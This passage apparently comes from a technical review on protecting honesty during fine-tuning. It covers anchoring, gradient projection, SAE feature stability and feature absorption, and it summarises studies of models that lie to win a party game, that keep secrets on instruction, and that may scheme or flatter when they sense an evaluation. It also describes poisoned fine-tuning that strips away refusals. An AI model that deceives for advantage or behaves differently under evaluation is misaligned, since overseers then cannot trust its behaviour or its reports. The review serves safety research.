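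Anchoring holds the old model's outputs still. The developer adds a penalty, weighted by a number β, that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old one's. If the penalty applies to the same prompts as the new task, the two goals conflict. Chen and colleagues derive approximately where training settles:

new probabilities = (target + β × old probabilities) / (1 + β),

where the target gives the training answer a probability of 1. If the old model gave that answer 10% and β is 1, the new model stops at 55%. Lowering β to 0.25 raises this to 82% but weakens the anchor.

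Applying the penalty to other prompts avoids the conflict, but then the method protects only the behavior those prompts bring out, as mixing does. Anchoring also preserves whatever dispositions the old model had, including any tendency to deceive. In tests by Chen and colleagues on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, anchoring took 1.6 to 1.9 times as much GPU time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the old model also has to process the text.

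### Making updates perpendicular, and why they run out of room

Behaviours with perpendicular gradients barely affect each other, so the developer can take the task's gradient and subtract the part that points along the protected behaviour's gradient. In the two-score example, a step that would have raised honesty by 0.5 and deception by 0.3 now raises honesty by 0.32 and leaves deception unchanged.

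A version that needs less compute works one layer at a time. By the layer formula, making either the input overlap or the output overlap zero is enough. The developer records the activations that the protected prompts feed into the layer and removes those directions from every update, so the layer's output on those prompts does not change.

Each independent direction that the method protects leaves one fewer for learning. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 input dimensions. If the method protects 2,000 of them, an update in a random direction keeps on average 304/2,304, or about 13%, of its squared length. If it protects all 2,304, the layer can't learn anything. A model in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the method can't protect every feature and still let the layer learn.

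Gradients with respect to all the weights have billions of dimensions, so a developer can project out many more directions before running out. But this requires a gradient for every protected behaviour, and each gradient is accurate only near the weights at which the developer computed it. Adam's rescaling can also tilt a projected gradient back towards the direction that the projection removed. The gradient-based method that Chen and colleagues tested took 1.3 to 1.35 times the usual GPU time on the same range of models.

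Some methods instead fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task, then combine the weight changes along perpendicular directions. This keeps the changes separate in a linear network, but a nonlinear unit mixes them again. If a unit squares its input, and two tasks raise that input by 0.1 and 0.2, the output includes an extra 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 that neither task would have produced alone.

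### Freezing and pruning weights

Another approach is to find the weights the new task depends on and freeze the rest. The version in the comparison, from Chen, Zhu and Wang's own earlier work, freezes half of the model's parameters. The frozen weights can't drift, but the free ones usually serve other features too, so training still changes behaviour outside the task.

One pruning method, applied after training, discards 90% to 99% of the weight changes at random and scales up the rest to keep the average effect the same. According to the theory, most of the changes only cancel interference on the narrow data, so the model can do without them. But the scaling adds random error with a variance proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction discarded. This factor is 9 when 90% of the changes are discarded and 99 when 99% are. Because the choice is random, this method removes useful and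 harmful changes in the same proportion.

Training can also find a way around a restriction on the weights, as it did when Nadaf blocked the persona directions.

### Limiting how far the predictions drift

Chen and colleagues propose a loss called AEGIS, which constrains the model's final activations through the margins between competing tokens. Before fine-tuning, they run the original model on varied general text. At each position, they record how far the correct token's score exceeds every other token's, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors involved. Each competing token gets an allowed width, larger for close competitors and very small for implausible ones.

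During fine-tuning, AEGIS penalises any margin (the right token's lead over a competing token) that moves further than its width allows or falls below zero. For example, if a margin with a width of 0.05 shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, it has moved by 0.12, and the penalty applies to the excess of 0.07. The loss first subtracts any shift that all the margins share, so the model can become more confident in the right token without a penalty. It also checks thousands of competing tokens at each position, so a given amount of general text should protect more than it does with the usual loss.

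They tested this against one method from each of the other families on 14 tasks, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The general score is the average accuracy on 44 benchmarks unrelated to the training, and GPU time is relative to the first row.

| Method | Mathematics | General | GPU time |
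|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss with general data mixed in | 71.4% | 66.8% | 1 |
| General data chosen for variety | 72.5% | 67.6% | About 1 |
| Anchoring to the old outputs | 72.8% | 66.1% | 1.63 |
| Adjusting the gradients | 72.8% | 67.7% | 1.27 |
| Merging along perpendicular weight directions | 62.9% | 62.8% | About 1 |
| Freezing half of the weights | 72.3% | 66.9% | About 1 |
| Discarding most weight changes | 63.4% | 60.7% | About 1 |
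| AEGIS | 73.9% | 68.3% | 1.26 |

AEGIS had the best general score, or tied for it, in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and task, though its lead was usually small. The paper reports the variation between five repeated runs only as a variance below 0.03, and a typical difference of 0.03 between runs would exceed most of the gaps in the table. Still, one method is unlikely to come first so often by chance. The merging method was trained without any general data, so its low score is weak evidence about perpendicular weights. AEGIS took about 1.3 to 1.4 times the usual GPU time on larger models and twice the usual time on a 3-billion-parameter model.

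The evidence that AEGIS works by reducing interference is weaker. Chen and colleagues counted how often, on general text, the original model ranked the right token above a competitor but the fine-tuned model did not. AEGIS led to 26% to 35% fewer of these new errors than the average of the other methods, which is roughly what it was built to do. The published counts are also inconsistent. After training on mathematics with the ordinary loss, 18.6 million original errors, minus 5.7 million corrected, plus 2.3 million new ones, should leave about 15.1 million, but the reported total is 4.4 million.

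None of these benchmarks measured honesty or deception. AEGIS protects the margins that the general text exercises, so it could protect a rare deceptive tendency no better than the other methods do. A penalty on chosen features, like the one Ustaomeroglu and Qu used, can be more specific, but the behaviour may return through other features.

### Turning features apart

A developer could also try to remove the overlap itself. In the toy network, one way is to add random noise along the protected feature's direction during fine-tuning. A second feature whose direction has overlap c with the protected one picks up c times the noise, so its average squared error rises in proportion to c². Training can lower this error by rotating the second feature until the two are perpendicular. The penalty is the same for opposite directions as for identical ones, so the method also separates features that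 point in opposite directions.

The loss from protecting one feature depends on the number of dimensions. In the pentagon network, everything perpendicular to the protected feature lies on one line. That line holds at most two features, pointing in opposite directions, so the network would have to give up two of its five features. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, protecting one feature uses up only one of them.

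The noise also spoils the protected feature's readout, so the developer has to switch the noise off whenever that feature is active. This is difficult if the feature often appears with others, as features in real text do. The method is unproven in language models, where the developer would first have to find the feature. It also wouldn't affect a link that runs through a shared mechanism or later layers. Bhandari and colleagues found that making steering directions perpendicular removed few side effects.

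### Truthfulness and refusal

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) shows that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, and describes an attempt to prevent this. Truthfulness here means giving correct facts that the model has available, which differs from honesty in the sense of not misleading anyone.

They trained a very small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave them a direction that makes the model less accurate, and they steered the model in the opposite direction. They then measured its accuracy on held-out questions and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks.

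| Steering strength towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength 2, the model gained about one point of accuracy and refused slightly less often. At strength 5, it gained 12 points and answered most harmful requests. Two published methods for improving truthfulness also weakened refusal in the same model. However, a push at strength 5 might damage refusal in any direction, so a random direction of equal size would have been a useful control.

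Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the link to attention heads that serve both behaviours. They switched off each head in turn and measured how much the probabilities of the right and wrong answers fell, then did the same with refusals and harmful answers. Many of the same heads mattered for both. Disabling the 20 most important shared heads made the model answer many more harmful requests. This is evidence of shared components, but one head can write two perpendicular features, so it doesn't distinguish superposition from a shared mechanism.

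To protect refusal, they trained an SAE on the outputs of the attention layers. They used about 200 harmful prompts to identify the dictionary features behind refusal, and 500 commonsense questions with incorrect answers attached to identify those behind wrong answers, then discarded any feature that appeared in both groups. During fine-tuning, they removed the part of each gradient step that lay in the subspace defined by the remaining refusal features. This applies the perpendicular-gradient method to only a small set of directions, so most directions remain available for learning.

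They tested it by fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions, once with clean data and once with 10% harmful instructions and answers added. In the control, they protected 100 randomly chosen dictionary features per layer.

| Fine-tuning | Data | Commonsense accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | Clean | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
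| Random features protected | Clean | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Refusal features protected | Clean | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Poisoned | 80.6% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Random features protected | Poisoned | 82.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Refusal features protected | Poisoned | 82.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The improvement with clean data is small in absolute terms, about a dozen of the 500 AdvBench prompts. With poisoned data the effect is large, and the random control shows that the choice of features mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same protection cut unsafe answers after poisoned training from 14.0% to zero on AdvBench and from 30.0% to 3.5% on StrongReject. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, protection slightly lowered the Llama model's average score over seven reasoning and language tasks, by 1.3 points with clean data and 1.8 points with poisoned data.

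The "ordinary" rows in the table are for methods that train a small add-on to the weights, as the protected version does. The paper also claims a gain of about 19 points over fine-tuning the whole model, but this uses an average of 56.15% for whole-model fine-tuning. The seven scores behind that average actually have a mean of 68.7%, which makes the gain about 6 points.

The experiment also didn't test the original problem directly, because Mahmoud and colleagues protected refusal while training the model on commonsense questions, not while steering or training it towards truthfulness. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% to 36.5% with protection and fell to 33.2% without it, so truthfulness improved slightly while refusal held. Steering had produced a far larger gain, but it removed most of the model's refusals.

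It is unclear why protecting a subspace worked here when Nadaf's attempt to block persona directions failed. Nadaf was trying to stop training from creating a new disposition, which it could do in many ways, while Mahmoud and colleagues were trying to preserve an existing one, which may depend on fewer components. If that explains the difference, protecting honesty while a model learns something else would be easier than preventing deception from growing, though protecting honesty would still depend on the SAE having found the right features.

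## Whether sparse dictionary features can be the units training selects among

Mahmoud and colleagues could protect refusal during fine-tuning because an SAE had given them a list of features to protect. A more ambitious use of dictionary features would treat them as the things that training itself strengthens and weakens. Honesty and deception would then be separate entries in the dictionary, or separate groups of entries, and a developer could watch one grow while the other stayed the same. To be a selectable unit of this kind, a dictionary feature would have to meet four conditions:

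- An independent analysis of the same model finds it again.
- It is neither a fragment of a larger feature nor a bundle of several.
- Changing it changes the behaviour.
- Training can change it without changing its rivals.

A feature can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The toxic persona feature that Wang et al. found strongly affects misbehaviour, but that doesn't show whether another sparse autoencoder would learn the same feature or whether training could strengthen it alone.

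### Finding the same feature twice

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If a dictionary lists the model's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. The activations came from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and each dictionary had 32,768 features.

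They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Chance can't explain the matches, because the largest cosine between a given direction and 32,768 random ones in Pythia's 768 dimensions would be about 0.16.

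Training more SAEs increased the share of matched features only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share of matched features fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Many unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted when it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet its cosine similarity with the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So a label that fits a feature well, such as "deception", is not evidence that a second analysis would find the same feature.

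In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

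Deleting stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, against 11.3% for stable features.

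This is somewhat encouraging for anyone looking for a disposition, which is unlikely to be a fragment of spelling. But the results concern features in general, and a developer would have to run the same test on a particular deception feature before relying on it. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The main type in the study, a TopK SAE that keeps the 64 strongest features for each token, reproduced 89% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that penalises the total strength of its active features had 0.3% unstable features at a similar sparsity, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance.

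Unstable features are not simply noise. Two dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space with different directions, as in this example with three dimensions:

| Direction | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

The directions within each dictionary are perpendicular to one another, and both dictionaries span the same space. But no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

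Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own. In a synthetic test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, they spread 80 features over the whole space and confined 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

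They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost no features were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Repeating the analysis with several seeds therefore catches a failure that reading the descriptions would miss.

### Fragments and bundles

A dictionary feature can reappear in every run and still be too broad or too narrow to be a unit training selects among. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller dictionary's reconstruction improved.

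Features from the larger dictionary that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one tended to improve the smaller dictionary when added to it, so they carried information it lacked. In a comparison of dictionaries with 1,536 and 768 features, 657 of the 1,536 were in this group. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. So a dictionary without a deception feature is only weak evidence that the model has none.

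Adding a feature from the larger SAE usually made the smaller SAE's reconstruction worse if the smaller SAE already had a close match, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Some of these added features were more specific versions of a single feature in the smaller SAE. Others resembled several of its features, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them into one.

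Training can cause an SAE to merge features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active each time. A larger dictionary can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active feature. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations.

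To test for bundles, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. These explained 55% of the variance in the directions, which is far from a full account. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

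*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two related failures. In feature splitting, one general feature breaks into several specific ones, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word does.

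The same thing could happen to a deception feature. Suppose a model represents deception in general along (1, 0), and adds a component along (0, 1) when the deception consists of hiding a car's defects. The activation for such a lie is (1, 1). These two dictionaries both reproduce it exactly:

| Dictionary | General feature | Specific feature | Active features | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
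| Separate | (1, 0), active at 1 | (0, 1), active at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0), silent | (0.71, 0.71), active at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

An SAE's sparsity penalty, whether on the number of active features or on their total strength, favours the absorbed dictionary, in which the "deception" feature responds to every lie except the ones about cars. A developer who watched that feature during honesty training could see it fall to zero while the model kept lying about cars.

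The proposed remedy, C²R, calculates its penalty over a batch of texts. It squares each feature's activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the results for the two features. If one of ten deceptive texts concerns a car, the penalty is √10 + 1 = 4.16 for the separate dictionary and √9 + 1.41 = 4.41 for the absorbed one, so training with it favours the separate features. In this example, the advantage disappears if at least half of the deceptive texts are about cars. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to features with similar directions, and found that the condition their proof requires held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

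*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which deception features fail to activate. In an adapted party game, the model secretly leads one of two teams, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though each had between 2 and 30 trials.

The researchers then examined examples of these lies with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" responded reliably. Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could inaccurate labels, since a feature that responds to texts about betrayal might not respond when the model itself misleads someone.

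### How much an SAE's test scores show

Researchers usually judge dictionaries by indirect tests, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

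When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, counting any match with a cosine above 0.8, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. Features related to a model's own deception may well be rare in the ordinary text that SAEs are trained on, which would make them easy to miss.

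For real activations, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which they restricted part of the learning. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another they could turn only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder stayed random. The restricted versions came close to the normal ones on every test:

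| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a named concept from the dictionary | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The last row also matters for the condition about behaviour, because it shows that a direction can help change the output without being one of the model's units.

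However, a direction that stays "close to random" can still learn more than that phrase suggests. If its cosine with its starting value is 0.8, it has turned by 37°, and its cosine with a real feature could be about 0.6. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Shi and colleagues add that the restricted SAEs still learned thresholds and whichever matrix was left free. In a test on a specific circuit in GPT-2 small, a dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

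They also describe tests on a model trained to predict chess moves, where researchers know which facts about the board the model should track. Individual dictionary features identified these facts with a score of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a random network and 0.98 for simple probes. So SAEs learn something real about a model, but here they captured much less than was available.

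### Whether changing the feature changes the behaviour

The strongest result for control comes from Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a layer computes, so its features connect the layer's input to its output. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, and then a user asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

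They traced which transcoder features linked words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the reply, and kept the 112 that flipped a reply when steered. They then steered the ten that appeared most often, adding or subtracting five times each feature's normal activation. Subtracting made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Adding made the model keep the word secret in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had kept it secret.

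The features clearly matter for keeping the secret, but the 50% is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply represent a tendency to deceive, because strengthening such a tendency should not make the model give the secret away. A large change to the features in either direction may disrupt whatever computation keeps the word hidden.

The test was also partly circular, because the list contained only features that had already flipped a reply. The comparison groups came from the same list, so they show that the top ten have more effect than other features on it, but not that deception-related features have more effect than arbitrary ones. Weakening the most influential pair, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", made the model reveal the word in every case, while weakening other pairs from the top ten did so in 45.8% of cases on average. Keeping a secret on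 instruction is quite different from misleading a user for gain, so these may be features for confidentiality rather than deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lying for advantage and got the opposite result. In a version of their game about snails and slugs, they steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 dictionary features related to deception, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model kept lying about its team both when they turned these features down as far as the tool allowed and when they turned them up. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering did work for at least some topics.

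The authors call these findings preliminary. The feature labels may be wrong, or lying in this game may depend on many features at once, in which case turning down one would do little. Lying probably doesn't resist steering in general. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that steering an agent shortly before its decision changed how often it was dishonest, from a baseline of 50%, although the strongest steering also produced more invalid outcomes. That study used a different model and task, so the contrast doesn't show that the dictionary caused the failure in the game.

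A feature can also change a behaviour without being specific to one disposition. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why models sometimes behave differently when they seem to be under evaluation in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. One explanation is scheming, in which a model conceals its goals to avoid being modified. Another is sycophancy, in which it does what it thinks the researchers expect.

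One experiment used two groups of SAE features in GPT-OSS-20B, one that responded to prompts about pleasing evaluators and another that responded to prompts about getting caught or protecting goals. The researchers told the model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a function expects) to its code only if it suspected an evaluation, so they could use the type hints to measure how well it distinguished evaluations from other situations. Steering with either group improved this detection by a similar amount.

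If the two groups of features were units for two rival dispositions, this behaviour could not distinguish them. But each group contained only the ten features that responded most strongly to a handful of test prompts, so both may have included features for thinking about tests in general. A comparison with unrelated features would show whether the effect was related to either disposition.

### Deception that returns after removal

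If deception depended on a few dictionary features, deleting them should remove it permanently. Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) tested this on DistilGPT-2, a small model with 82 million parameters, and defined deception as giving a false answer when prompted for one. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted up to 50 dictionary features that responded most to false statements, fine-tuned the model on 1,000 false statements, and measured deception again.

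The measure of deception dropped sharply after every deletion and recovered during the fine-tuning that followed, often to a higher level than before. Meanwhile the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose steadily from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concluded that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

The evidence for this is weak. Fine-tuning a model on false statements would teach it to produce them whether or not it already had a deception feature. The measure is also a poor indicator of lying because it is based on the dictionary features' activations, not the model's answers. It divides a feature's largest activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones, so a feature that responded identically to both would usually score above 1. Kapelko also acknowledges that the experiment had no control in which random features were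 deleted, so the rising perplexity could come from repeated deletion and retraining of any kind.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 20 features behind emergent misalignment, the behaviour came back with more training and seemed to use other features. This is still consistent with better evidence from a larger model, because a dictionary feature can control a behaviour in the trained model without being the only route by which training can produce it.

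### Why a clean dictionary does not imply separate training

Researchers fit a dictionary to the activations of a finished model, whereas training changes the weights without using the dictionary. Even a dictionary with a separate entry for every feature would therefore not show whether a gradient step could change one feature alone.

Here is a case with no overlap at all. An honesty feature and a deception feature have perpendicular directions and are never active on the same prompt. An SAE would have no trouble separating them. But the same component produces both, so the honesty feature has strength g × u and the deception feature has strength g × v, where g is a weight they share. Start with g = 1, u = 2 and v = 1, and take one gradient step of size 0.1 to strengthen honesty:

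| | g | u | v | Honesty | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.2 |

Deception grows by 20% although nothing in the dictionary links it to honesty. The two features are linked through their gradients with respect to the weights, which are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their inner product of 2, times the step size, gives the increase of 0.2. So researchers who want to know whether training can change two dictionary features separately should compare these gradients, on prompts where each feature is active, instead of the decoder directions.

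It is also hard to check whether training has changed a feature. In an early version of the experiment on DistilGPT-2, Kapelko kept deleting the same dictionary entries after the first round of fine-tuning. Perplexity jumped to 120, and Kapelko concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's representations so much that the old dictionary no longer described them. Fitting a new dictionary after training avoids this problem, but two dictionaries fitted to the same unchanged model can disagree about more than half of their features. A developer who found that a deception feature had disappeared after honesty training would need several dictionaries from before and after to tell whether the training or a different random seed was responsible.

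### The reply that training selects behaviour

One could object that none of this matters, because training rewards behaviour and so strengthens mechanisms that lead to rewarded answers and weakens those that lead to penalised ones, even if they share weights. Baek and colleagues cite a model of this kind by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, the "behavioral selection model", in which optimisation favours whatever passes the selection criteria, including systems that behave well only under observation. On this view, the units of selection are the causes of the behaviour, whether or not they appear in an SAE's dictionary.

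The reply is right about long training runs on data that distinguish the two dispositions. In the example with the shared weight g, further training that penalised deception could lower v to zero. Deception would disappear and honesty would keep its strength, although both depend on g. Training can eventually separate the two features if they differ in some of their weights.

Reward alone can't select between two dispositions that lead to the same behaviour on the training data. A model might behave well because it is honest, because it wants a high rating, or because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. If all three dispositions produce the same answers, they receive the same reward, and what training strengthens depends on the weights.

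Suppose two such mechanisms share no weights, and each acts through two equal weights in a chain, so that its strength is their product. One has a strength of 0.4 and the other 0.1, and the reward increases with the sum of the strengths. After one step of size 0.1, each weight grows by 10%, so both strengths grow by 21%, to 0.484 and 0.121. The stronger mechanism gains four times as much as the weaker one, but their ratio stays the same for as long as the reward keeps improving, so rewarding the behaviour does not select between them.

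Baek and colleagues also trained models to be more sycophantic, which gives some evidence about whether training can change one disposition without changing its rivals. The models became better at detecting evaluations, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the four. But other measures, including willingness to lie on factual questions, rose by less than five percentage points. These small increases are encouraging, though a factual quiz gives a model little reason to deceive anyone. The researchers did not track dictionary features during this training, so the result does not show whether any feature changed alone.

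### Subspaces and pieces of the weights as alternatives

If individual directions are unreliable, a subspace might be a better unit. Two dictionaries that split a subspace into different directions would still span the same subspace, as in the example with three dimensions. A developer can also protect a whole subspace from training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for refusal.

The reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found are far too large to stand for one disposition, however. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A small subspace is more useful, but it could contain both honesty and deception, and training that acted on the whole subspace would then change both.

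A subspace can also control a behaviour without meeting the last condition. Changing activations along Nadaf's persona directions controlled the spread of misalignment, but blocking weight updates along those directions did not stop it.

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this gap by starting from the weights. Shi and colleagues describe it as a family of methods that split the trained weights themselves into components. The simplest component is a table of the form u vᵀ, which reads how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. By the layer formula, a gradient step on an input h with output push δ changes the strength of this component by

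η (u · δ)(v · h).

Two components of this kind have an overlap of (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂), so they are perpendicular if either their reading directions or their writing directions are. A layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 inputs and 2,304 outputs therefore has room for about 5.3 million mutually perpendicular components, while its output activation space has only 2,304 perpendicular directions.

Such components could separate behaviors that a dictionary would merge. Suppose one component makes a model state falsehoods when the prompt asks for them, and another does so when a lie would be profitable. If both write along the same "false statement" direction, an SAE on the layer's output would find a single feature. But because the components read different inputs, a plain gradient step on prompts of one kind would not change the other component. Developers would then have two units to train against,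 which fits the partial overlap that Luikham measured between instructed and spontaneous deception.

Weight components would still have to pass the other tests. A method that looks for a few simple components could split or merge them, or find different ones from a different seed, as SAEs do. None of the experiments on honesty and deception described here decomposed weights this way, so the only argument so far for doing so is geometric. Even a correct decomposition would include a shared mechanism, such as the representation of truth, only once, so training could separate honesty and deception only through the components they don't share.
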